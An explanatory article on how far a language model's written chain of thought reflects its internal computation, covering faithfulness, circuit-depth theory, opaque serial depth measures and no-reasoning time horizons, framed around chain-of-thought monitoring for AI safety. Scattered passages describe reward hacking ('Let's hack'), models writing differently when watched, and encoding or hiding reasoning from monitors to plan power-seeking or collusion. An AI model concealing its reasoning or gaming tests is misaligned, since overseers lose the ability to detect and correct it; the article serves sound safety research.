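# Chain of thought as a proxy for what a language model computes: where it is close, where it fails, and how to measure the gap

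## What it means to treat written reasoning as a proxy

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm will typically write out Pythagoras' theorem, find that the third side is 13 cm, and add the three sides to get 30 cm. This working often improves the answer, and it seems to show a reader where the answer came from. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers built around chains of thought treated them as a means of interpreting the model, including 16 of the 42 medical papers. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) explained that the company's safety cases (its structured arguments that a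 system is safe enough) depend on being able to monitor its models, and that it has so far relied partly on their written reasoning to do so.

The text and the computation are nevertheless different things, and the difference starts with how the text comes about.

### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Software splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something about the noun that "it" refers to. A feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. Both steps work by addition, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language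 Models* (2026) sets out:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

These intermediate numbers are called the model's activations. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one of those tokens, usually with some randomness. One run from input to next token is called a forward pass.

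*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Gaperon computes about 131,000 numbers for every token, even counting only the vector that leaves each layer. The output token is a single choice from a list. If the list has 100,000 entries, the choice carries at most about 17 bits, the equivalent of 17 yes-or-no answers, so most of what happens in a forward pass cannot appear in the token it produces.

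The software writes a second token by appending the first to the input and running the network again. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) writes this loop as Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where Sₖ is the text so far, M is the model and ⊕ means "followed by". The paper compares the model to a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but whose memory resets every ten seconds. The person may add one word to the board before each reset, so whatever they need later has to be on the board. In practice the software caches some activations from earlier positions, but this only saves time, since the same tokens would produce the same activations again.

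Information can also travel between positions without becoming text, but only from lower layers to higher ones. A result that the network computes at layer 20 is available to later positions from layer 21 upward, and it can get back to layer 1 only as a token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases much of its case for reading the text on this fact.

Some newer designs allow more computation between one token and the next. Fortune (2026) covered reports that OpenAI's Astra model does this through "recurrent depth", which means running layers more than once. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes his statement.

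### Prompted reasoning and trained reasoning

A model can come to write a chain of thought in two ways, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

The older way to get written reasoning from a model is to prompt for it. Around 2022, researchers found that a few worked examples, or just an instruction to think step by step, made models write intermediate steps and get more answers right. The model produces these steps as it would any other output. Korbak and colleagues point out that training a model to give answers that look helpful and harmless therefore also shapes the steps, which limits how far one can trust them.

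Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and the training process scores the final answers and adjusts the network to make token sequences that led to good scores more likely. This produces long chains of thought, often with false starts and checks. In the plain form of this method, nobody grades the reasoning itself. Korbak and colleagues liken the written steps to activations because training shapes both only through their contribution to the answer. The steps may therefore contain things that training penalises in the answer, such as an intention to cheat, which a monitor could then detect. However, nothing in the reward keeps the text readable or its words in their ordinary senses.

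### Reading the text as one reads an instrument

Treating a chain of thought as a proxy means treating it as evidence about the model's computation, rather than as the computation itself. How good the evidence is depends on how the computation produces the text. Similarly, the liquid in a thermometer rises because heat makes it expand, and anyone who knows this can infer the temperature from the column and can also tell when to distrust it, for instance when the bulb hangs in direct sun. Psychologists have argued over the human version of this problem. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, concluded that people who explain their own judgments often rely on general theories about what would plausibly cause such a judgment, rather than observing the process directly. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that such reports are usable data once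 researchers have a theory of how people produce them, and that people can reliably report what they are attending to as they work.

A thermometer barely changes the temperature of the room it measures, but written reasoning can help cause the answer it is supposed to be evidence about, because it goes back into the network as input. Influencing the answer and describing how it arose are therefore separate properties, and a text can have either one without the other.

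### Three questions about the same text

Faithfulness is how accurately the written reasoning represents the process that produced the answer. Tokens carry too few bits for the text to describe that process completely, so faithfulness comes in degrees, and people use different standards for it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* distinguishes a strict standard, under which a single lie or small omission makes a text unfaithful, from a relaxed one, which a text can meet by containing every major step. Barez and colleagues require not only accuracy but also that the steps be sound reasoning and that the conclusion depend on them.

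Causal dependence is how much the answer changes when someone edits the written reasoning. Informativeness is how much a reader can correctly infer from the text about the model's process or behaviour, even where the text is not fully faithful.

Suppose a model has to add 17, 26 and 38, writes "17 + 26 = 43, and 43 + 38 = 81", and answers 81. In the simplest version, the network works out 43, writes it down, reads it back and adds 38. If an experimenter changes the written 43 to 53, the answer becomes 91. The text describes both steps correctly, the answer depends on it, and a reader learns from it, but it leaves out how the network got from 17 and 26 to 43.

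The network could instead do both additions in its activations while it processes the question, so that it has 81 before it writes a word. The text would be the same and would still describe the two steps faithfully, but changing 43 to 53 in it would not change the answer, because the answer does not depend on the text.

Or suppose someone had pencilled "81" beside the question and the model copied it. The model writes the same sum and adds that the result agrees with the note. This account is false because it describes copying as checking, and editing the 43 would again change nothing. The account is still useful because it shows the reader that the note was in the model's input and that the model may have used it.

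The opposite failure is a private code, which Levy and colleagues illustrate with a number sequence. In our example, the model could write every intermediate result ten too high and subtract ten when reading it back. It would write 53 instead of 43, then give the correct answer, 81. If the experimenter changes 53 to 63, the answer becomes 91, so it depends on the written number as strongly as in the first version. But a reader would see an arithmetic error followed by a correct answer, with no explanation of how the model got there.

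Papers in this field often use "faithful" for more than one of these properties, so a reader comparing their results has to check which is meant. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) judges faithfulness by whether the prompt influences the answer through the written reasoning or directly, bypassing it. On that criterion alone, the coded text would pass, and the accurate description of a sum already done in the activations would fail. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) instead treats faithfulness as a relation between how the internal states develop and how the visible text develops, which is closer to the sense given above. Papers also differ in how much text they judge at once. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) observes that most methods judge a whole response, though one sentence in it may contribute to the calculation while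 the sentences around it do not.

Levy and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from cases like the coded sum, arguing that the written tokens are best understood as the stored state of a calculation, not as an explanation of it. Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term is calculated from all the earlier ones. The program has to produce 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 before it reaches 42, but that list doesn't explain 42 because it doesn't include the rule. They are right that such a record is incomplete, but it can still be informative. Someone who reads the list learns how far the program has got and would notice if one of the numbers were wrong. METR takes roughly this view of models. It treats the chain of thought as a tool, and holds that watching how a model uses it can be revealing even when the text is a poor account of the model's own reasoning.

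### Why one might expect the text to be informative

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons, the first of which is necessity. Some tasks require more dependent steps than a model can perform between one token and the next, a limit that researchers now express as circuit depth. The model cannot solve these tasks without writing, so the text has to serve as working memory, and information that the model is using must be somewhere in it.

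The information could be necessary and still be illegible, because the model could write it in the private code. Legibility also requires that models use words more or less as people do. The basis for this claim is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text that people wrote. Sheffield and colleagues relate the argument that a model gets better at this by giving words the meanings their human writers gave them, and that later training starts from those habits. Levy and colleagues, despite their doubts, allow that this may be so, because an elaborate code might go against what the model learned in pretraining or might take extra computation. Only observation can settle how far the habits survive heavy reinforcement learning.

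The second reason is propensity: models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their tests. A monitor reading the text can catch such cases whether or not the model needed to write its reasoning down. But propensity is less reliable than need. A length penalty during training might teach a model to leave out steps, and a model that has information about being monitored might write differently. Korbak and colleagues say nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far is due to need and how much to propensity. The distinction matters because propensity offers little assurance about a model that has an incentive to conceal its reasoning.

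Neither reason guarantees that the text shows the whole computation. Even on a hard task, the text may contain the reasoning that had to be written down while other reasoning, possibly the part a monitor is looking for, stays in the activations. Both reasons may also weaken with time. Pachocki and colleagues found that base models that predict text better also reason better without writing, which leaves fewer tasks where writing is necessary. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability, a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on instruction, which makes habit a less reliable reason to trust the text. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

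### The kinds of evidence

Theorists use a network's architecture to work out how long a calculation it can perform before it must write down an intermediate result. Experimenters measure which problems models can solve when they must answer immediately. Both kinds of work help show when a model needs written reasoning, but neither can show whether a given piece of reasoning accurately describes what the model computed.

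To check whether written reasoning matches a model's computation, a researcher needs independent evidence of what produced the answer. Researchers can plant a hint in the prompt and see whether the written reasoning mentions it. They can also edit the written steps to test whether the answer depends on them. Cutting the text short, or training a small classifier on the model's activations, can reveal that the model had settled on its answer long before writing it. Interpretability researchers attempt the most direct comparison, between the written steps and the steps they can trace inside the network. Records of ordinary use and of training show how models behave outside a test, but the true cause of an answer is much harder to establish there. Because two methods can give different results for the same text, some researchers have begun to test the methods themselves on models whose real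 process they know in advance.

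## What a model's architecture forces it to write down

Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity depends on some calculations being too long for one forward pass. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has tools for identifying them.

### Serial and parallel work

Suppose there are five cups in a row and a list of 1,000 rearrangements to apply, such as "swap the first and third cups". One person applying them in order needs 1,000 steps. A team of 500 needs only ten rounds. Each person merges two neighbouring rearrangements into one, then 250 people merge the results, and so on until a single rearrangement is left. Doubling the list adds one more round. Nobody knows how a team of reasonable size could finish in a fixed number of rounds however long the list is. But a fixed number of rounds is enough to add a list of numbers and find the remainder after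 division by 7, if each worker can count many items at once.

Computer scientists describe such problems with circuits, which are networks of simple operations (gates) joined by wires. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is how long the computation takes when gates run in parallel. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³. The gates in these circuits may take any number of inputs, and they include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

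*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) showed that a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its numerical precision is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. A longer input makes the corresponding circuit wider but no deeper. The paper argues that this limit comes from the parallel design that makes transformers practical to train at scale, and that other massively parallel networks probably share it. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to far higher precision than any real model uses. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that fixed precision tightens the limit to AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates. A model in this class cannot determine whether a long enough input contains an odd or even number of ones.

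### What written steps add

Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer writing T steps can simulate any circuit with T gates. In their construction, the model computes one gate per step. Attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs from the text so far, the feed-forward part computes the result, and the model writes it as the next token. The next forward pass starts from that token at layer 1, so all the model's layers are available again for the next gate.

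Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that how much this helps depends on the number of steps. If the number of steps grows only with log n, the transformer can solve only problems in L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with logarithmic memory. If it grows in proportion to n, the transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once while tracking one of a fixed number of states. A finite automaton can solve the cup problem by using the current order of the cups as its state. With a polynomial number of steps, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

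Li and colleagues explain why a very short text adds so little. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are 2ᵀ possible texts of length T, which is only n texts when T is log₂ n. A shallow circuit can try all of them at once and keep the one whose steps are consistent. So a short chain of thought need not involve any serial work.

The same group trained small transformers on four tasks to test the theory. On the cup problem, models without a chain of thought mostly scored around 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5, while models that wrote out the running order solved it. The extra training signal in the worked steps could have explained this, so the researchers also trained models to predict the intermediate results without feeding them back in as input. These models did worse than those that wrote out the steps, both on the cup problem and on two other tasks that seem to need serial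 work, and the difference was largest for models with few layers. Shallow models could do modular addition, which can be computed in parallel, without writing out steps, at least at moderate lengths.

### The conjectures underneath

For fixed-precision transformers, the proof that writing helps needs no unproved assumption, because mathematicians have proved that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute some simple functions. At higher precision, the argument rests on conjectures. The cup problem is unsolvable without writing only if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, where NC¹ is the class of problems solvable by circuits of two-input gates with depth proportional to log n. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume that neither P nor NL equals TC⁰. NL includes problems such as deciding whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another. To show that logarithmically many steps are too few for the hardest problems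 in NL and P, they assume that neither class equals L.

AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in late 2026, so a conjecture that was safe to cite in 2023 needs checking. Aaronson reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. A day later, he reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that OpenAI had proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so no algorithm can bring it down to 2. Both results establish that a problem is hard, and the conjectures here assert the same about other problems, but neither result bears on whether TC⁰ equals NC¹. Sheffield and colleagues, who published a first version of their work in September 2026, before these two proofs, report that complexity theorists believe there are many simple functions that circuits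 of bounded depth and reasonable size cannot compute.

Another limitation of the theorems about added power is that they prove suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal also need slightly non-standard forms of attention and normalisation for their construction. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead proved limits on every transformer, however it was trained. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach on it. Replacing a model's chain of thought with text that does not depend on the chain's content, such as filler tokens, limits accuracy to the ceiling. If a model beats the ceiling, no fixed-depth computation can closely imitate its chains, so their tokens must build on one another over many rounds. Once the chain is complete, a single forward pass can get the answer from it.

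Small transformers behaved as these theorems predict. On problems like the one with the cups, models trained to write the running result answered correctly at every length from 8 to 128, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased that text. Models trained without a chain solved short lists and failed on long ones, and models with more layers solved longer lists before failing. So every model can do some serial work in its activations, and a deeper model can do more.

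For most tasks people give models, nobody knows the ceiling on what a model can do without writing. A study by He and colleagues found that erasing the chain of thought lowered open reasoning models' scores by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of competition mathematics problems. This is consistent with a low ceiling but doesn't establish one, since a different model might solve more of the problems without writing.

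### Putting a number on it

The theorems sort whole architectures into classes and give no figure for any particular model. Counting layers would give one, but people disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, used circuit depth instead. Their circuits work on real numbers, and each gate either combines two numbers (by adding, multiplying or taking the larger or smaller) or applies a function to one number. The depth of a network that computes the function f is

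Depth(f) = min over circuits C of [ max over paths P in C of length(P) ]

where C ranges over the circuits that compute f with a number of gates polynomial in the network's number of parameters. Taking the minimum makes the result independent of how programmers happened to write the network. The limit on size excludes giant tables that list the right output for every possible input, which would be shallow but impossibly large.

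The next step is to mark the points in the computation that a person could read. In an ordinary language model these are the tokens of the input, the chain of thought and the answer. For each readable point u, let fᵤ be the function that produces u from the readable points before it. Then

opaque serial depth = max over readable points u of Depth(fᵤ)

In other words, it is the longest stretch of computation between one readable point and the next.

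Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network's code describes one such circuit. The search algorithm starts at a readable point and works backwards through the operations that produced it, stopping wherever it reaches another readable point. At each operation, it adds the operation's depth to the largest total among that operation's inputs. It repeats this from every readable point and keeps the largest total. A sum of n numbers counts as depth ⌈log₂ n⌉ (log₂ n rounded up), because a circuit can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

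Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1) and replaces a negative result with zero (1), for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights, all at once (1), adds the four products (2) and replaces a negative result with zero (1), for a depth of 4.
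- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives these upper bounds at the longest input each model accepts:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

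The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Input length affects depth even less. The formula for the 1B model's depth is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the input length adds 8 to the depth.

### Architectures that pass on more than words

The depth is low because an ordinary transformer has to go through a token after every forward pass. Other designs remove that restriction. In the growth rates that Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive, L is the number of layers, D the length of the activation vectors, T the number of tokens and K the number of reasoning steps:

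| Architecture | What carries unread information onward | Opaque serial depth grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Nothing beyond one forward pass | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | A vector handed from each token to the next | (L + T) log D |
| Latent reasoning | Vectors that replace the written words | K L (log T + log D) |
| Opaque memory | Stored activations that later runs read and rewrite | No bound in these terms |

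With 50 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32,768 tokens, these formulas give 1,350 for the transformer and about 394,000 for the recurrent network, ignoring constant factors. A latent-reasoning model that takes 1,000 steps comes to 1.35 million. Meta's COCONUT, a latent-reasoning design, feeds the final vector of each pass back into the first layer instead of choosing a word.

The figure for recurrent networks is a worst case. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba, a recurrent design, has a mathematically equivalent parallel form, so its true depth is only moderately greater than a transformer's even when it runs one token at a time. Looped transformers multiply their depth by the number of times they run their layers. OpenAI's Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, and Sheffield and colleagues think it may be two or three times as deep as the company's earlier models. They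 also note that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor, but say the cause is unclear.

### Deciding what counts as readable

All these figures depend on which points someone has marked as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a point is readable. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the computation from what is written there. The other is to check whether training pushed that writing to resemble human text. They acknowledge that neither is a precise definition.

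Sheffield and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a more specific rule and called the result NLS depth (for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth). A point counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- The model has gained no new kinds of output there since.
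- Developers have not altered the model to treat the output as some other type of data.

A developer can check all this from the design and training plan before training begins, but the measure misses much of what happens to the text afterwards. A chain of thought still counts as readable even if reinforcement learning turns it into gibberish.

Their circuits also have more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit values. Several operations then fit into one gate, and side calculations can run in parallel with the main one. This brings the bound for Gemma 3 1B down to 1,954, less than half of DeepMind's 4,490 for the same network. For a standard transformer, a rough formula is

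NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

which gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976 for that model. Because so much depends on the counting rules, Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's. They found no open-weight model with a written chain of thought above 17,000. If past trends continue, they expect depth to double only every three to four years, whereas a switch to 1,000 steps of latent reasoning would multiply it by 1,000.

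The two groups disagree about token mixtures, where a model passes on a weighted blend of several possible words instead of choosing one. DeepMind's researchers count the blend as readable because it consists of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged, while Redwood's count it as opaque because pretraining never included such inputs. For a model that reasons in blends for 1,000 steps, the two classifications give results that differ by a factor of 1,000.

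Google's DiffusionGemma, a released model, has the same problem. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps. Between steps it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends possible tokens according to their probability. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated a bound of 608,016 if these intermediate states are unreadable, 28.6 times the 21,235 of the comparable Gemma 4 model. If they are readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The higher figure assumes all 48 steps, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut the bound to about a third.

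To find out which figure is more appropriate, the researchers removed every token with a probability below 3% from each blend. The model did as well as before on benchmarks, so it did not need the removed tokens. Even in the first steps, over 85% of the remaining tokens matched the final word at that position or a nearby one, or were close to it in meaning. This is good evidence for the lower figure, though it covers one model. Engels and colleagues warn that heavy reinforcement learning could make such states more opaque. Sheffield and colleagues still class the model as opaque and doubt that this kind of analysis will keep working as models grow.

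Even the lower figure holds only if somebody looks at the intermediate states. In one experiment, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, while writing "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". Someone who read only the finished text would not see a digit the calculation needed.

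### How much the bounds establish

An upper bound on what a model could do between readable points can exceed what the model actually does. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high NLS depth because each of its 61 layers runs two normalisation procedures, each 100 gates deep, which together add 12,200 to the depth. Each procedure handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it cannot do hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues treat the result as a flaw in their measure.

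Comparisons between models can mislead too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used an automatic calculator to study mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The calculator's bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those worked out by hand. It gave one mixture-of-experts model a depth of 4,096, against 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they concluded that the design probably lowers depth. But their model had 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and they evaluated it on 512 tokens instead of about 128,000. Engels and colleagues report the opposite pattern, with a depth of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts Gemma 4 26B and 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B, which is not a mixture-of-experts model.

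A more basic limitation is that a model's depth does not determine what its text will contain. He and colleagues point out that none of their theorems requires the chain to be faithful or readable. A model that wrote every intermediate result in a private code would satisfy them all. The theorems also apply only to long serial work, and much of the reasoning a monitor would want to know about is short. Sheffield and colleagues expect low depth to help mainly against behavior such as secretly planning to seize power, which seems to require developing and revising a strategy over many steps. They accept that a model could do some harmful things without much serial reasoning.

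### The argument from distributed computation

Barez and colleagues start from the same architecture and reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that a transformer processes information in many components at once, while a chain of thought presents one step after another. When asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model might recall the answer as a memorised fact, recognise 24 from the eight times table and carry out the division, all in one forward pass. A written explanation will usually describe only one of these routes, and may describe a long division that the model never performed. If a model has several ways to reach √144 = 12, deleting the line "144 = 12 × 12" from its working does not change the answer. Barez and colleagues conclude that written reasoning typically leaves out influential factors and is only a partial rationalisation after the fact. They acknowledge that the evidence comes mostly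 from smaller models, such as Llama-2 7B, but expect the mismatch to persist in larger ones because the architecture is the same.

The two arguments are largely compatible because they concern different parts of the process. The depth argument concerns what must carry over from one forward pass to the next, whereas Barez and colleagues mainly describe what happens inside a pass. A model can depend on the intermediate results it writes down without describing the parallel work that produced each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that a readable point shows a snapshot of the computation and not the algorithm behind it.

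The depth argument conflicts with evidence of rationalisation after the fact only if that evidence is taken to cover all written reasoning. A model can divide 24 by 3 or recall a square root before it writes anything, so the depth argument makes no prediction about the text for such shallow tasks. When a serial task is too long for one pass, the network does not contain the answer until the model has written the steps leading to it, so the text cannot be an afterthought. Parallel work can still influence every step. A model tracking cups through a long enough list of rearrangements has to write down their order from time to time, and a reader who understands the notation can check each entry. How the model combined the rearrangements between entries stays in its activations. The influence of a note in the prompt suggesting the final order might stay there too, since copying a suggestion takes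 very little depth.

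## What models can work out without writing anything

Opaque serial depth limits how much a model could work out between readable words, but a model may not have learned to use all of that capacity. Experimenters estimate how much it uses by making it answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. If the model can solve a problem this way, its chain of thought could leave out the steps that solve it. If the model succeeds only after writing, the writing probably contributed.

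### Making a model answer at once

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave each model ten example problems with only their answers, then told it to reply with just a number, without reasoning. For Anthropic's models, he also began the reply with "Answer:" so that the model had only to supply the number. His main test used 907 mostly easy problems from school mathematics competitions, such as counting the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right this way, and 91% when it could first write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

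Such percentages depend on how hard the problems happen to be, so researchers convert them into a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model should succeed half the time. To find it, researchers fit a logistic curve to the model's results, which amounts to

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

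where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the horizon, and s sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

Greenblatt did not time any students, but asked Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, a selective American school competition. With the question repeated five times in the prompt, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems estimated to take three to four minutes. If the estimates are all too high by the same factor, the model's horizon (the length of problem it solves half the time) is too long by that factor, but the growth rate from one model to the next is unaffected.

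### From three minutes to perhaps half an hour

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al.) applied the method much more widely. It tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related tasks. It used existing records of human times where possible, new timings for some other benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.7's estimates for the rest. As a second measure of difficulty, it used the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve each problem in eight attempts.

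GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes and a token horizon of about 1,500 o3-mini tokens. Since 2019 the time horizon has doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days) and the token horizon every 437 days. Doubling times for single domains ranged from 246 to 387 days. Restricting the analysis to questions with measured human times left the trend roughly the same.

Horizons for software tasks with written reasoning have doubled about twice as fast, every 182 days. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning. So up to GPT-5.5, the gap between what models could do with and without writing was widening, which is good for anyone who relies on the written reasoning to tell what a model computes.

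GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, narrowed that gap. Ward and colleagues had projected a silent horizon of seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Members of the team then ran Astra on 37 of their benchmarks. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) they put its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The gains were very uneven:

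| Benchmark, answered without reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| Chained look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grids) | 3% | 15% |

Astra's estimated horizon of 18.7 minutes depends heavily on the assumption that it would fail ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours. The team added these because Astra scored 98% or more on ten real benchmarks, so its results hardly fell as tasks got longer, and a curve fitted to the short-answer benchmarks gave an implausible horizon of 2.5 hours. Other choices of imaginary benchmark gave medians between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. GPT-5.5's estimate is no more certain, with an interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

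Even a well-measured horizon would only roughly predict success on any one task. In the fit that gave 18.7 minutes, s is 0.55. On that curve, Astra would solve 80% of tasks that take people about 1.5 minutes and about a fifth of those that take three hours. Its horizons on individual benchmarks range from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for a test of spotting sabotage in an AI agent's actions.

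The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, separately measured Astra on competition mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the institute's result as 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. The other team found a similar median of 24 minutes on its competition problems, but any old competition papers in the training data could have inflated both figures.

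Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They doubt it is enough for a long-term plan to gain power or collude with other copies of the model. They expected 25 minutes to allow considerably more subversion, and Astra may already have reached 25 minutes.

### Memory, and reasoning that the tester misses

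A model could also answer at once because it remembers the answer. Greenblatt tried several well-known problem sets, including past AIME papers, and found that Opus 4.5 got 80–90% of the problems right regardless of difficulty. A model working out the answers should do worse on harder problems, so he discarded those sets. On the 907 problems he kept, accuracy fell smoothly as difficulty rose.

Freshly generated arithmetic gives stronger evidence that models are not just recalling answers. Opus 4.5 solved 47% of random expressions with five to seven operations. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of similar expressions and 98.5% of multiplications of two four-digit numbers. There are about 40 million such multiplications, so the model can hardly have memorised them all. Memorisation could still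 contribute to the broader horizons, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their benchmarks test factual recall as well as reasoning.

The model may also reason in writing that the tester can't see. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt wrote the start of its replies and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong, but he says there is a small chance that the service he used sometimes failed to pass the reasoning on. The team that tested Astra used a low reasoning setting and recorded no hidden reasoning tokens.

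Other errors make the estimates too low. Reasoning models have had little training in answering immediately, so a better prompt might improve their results. A model might also learn to hide some of its reasoning inside an innocent-looking answer. Ward and colleagues therefore treat their horizons as lower bounds on what a model can do without showing its reasoning, but they do not claim that current models hide reasoning.

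### More tokens without more meaning

Written reasoning gives a model both words with content and extra positions in the text at which to run its layers. Researchers separate the two with filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem. A prompt might put a row of dots, or the numbers from 1 to 300, between every question and its answer. The filler is the same for every question, so if accuracy rises, its content cannot be the reason.

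Early models gained nothing from producing filler text before an answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) replaced chains of thought with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest chain, and found no benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau et al., 2024) reported the same for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, but also trained small transformers to use filler. On certain tasks, these matched models that wrote real steps. The training had to include worked steps that the network could carry out in parallel. This fits the theory, since dots add room for parallel computation but don't increase the number of steps the model can do in sequence.

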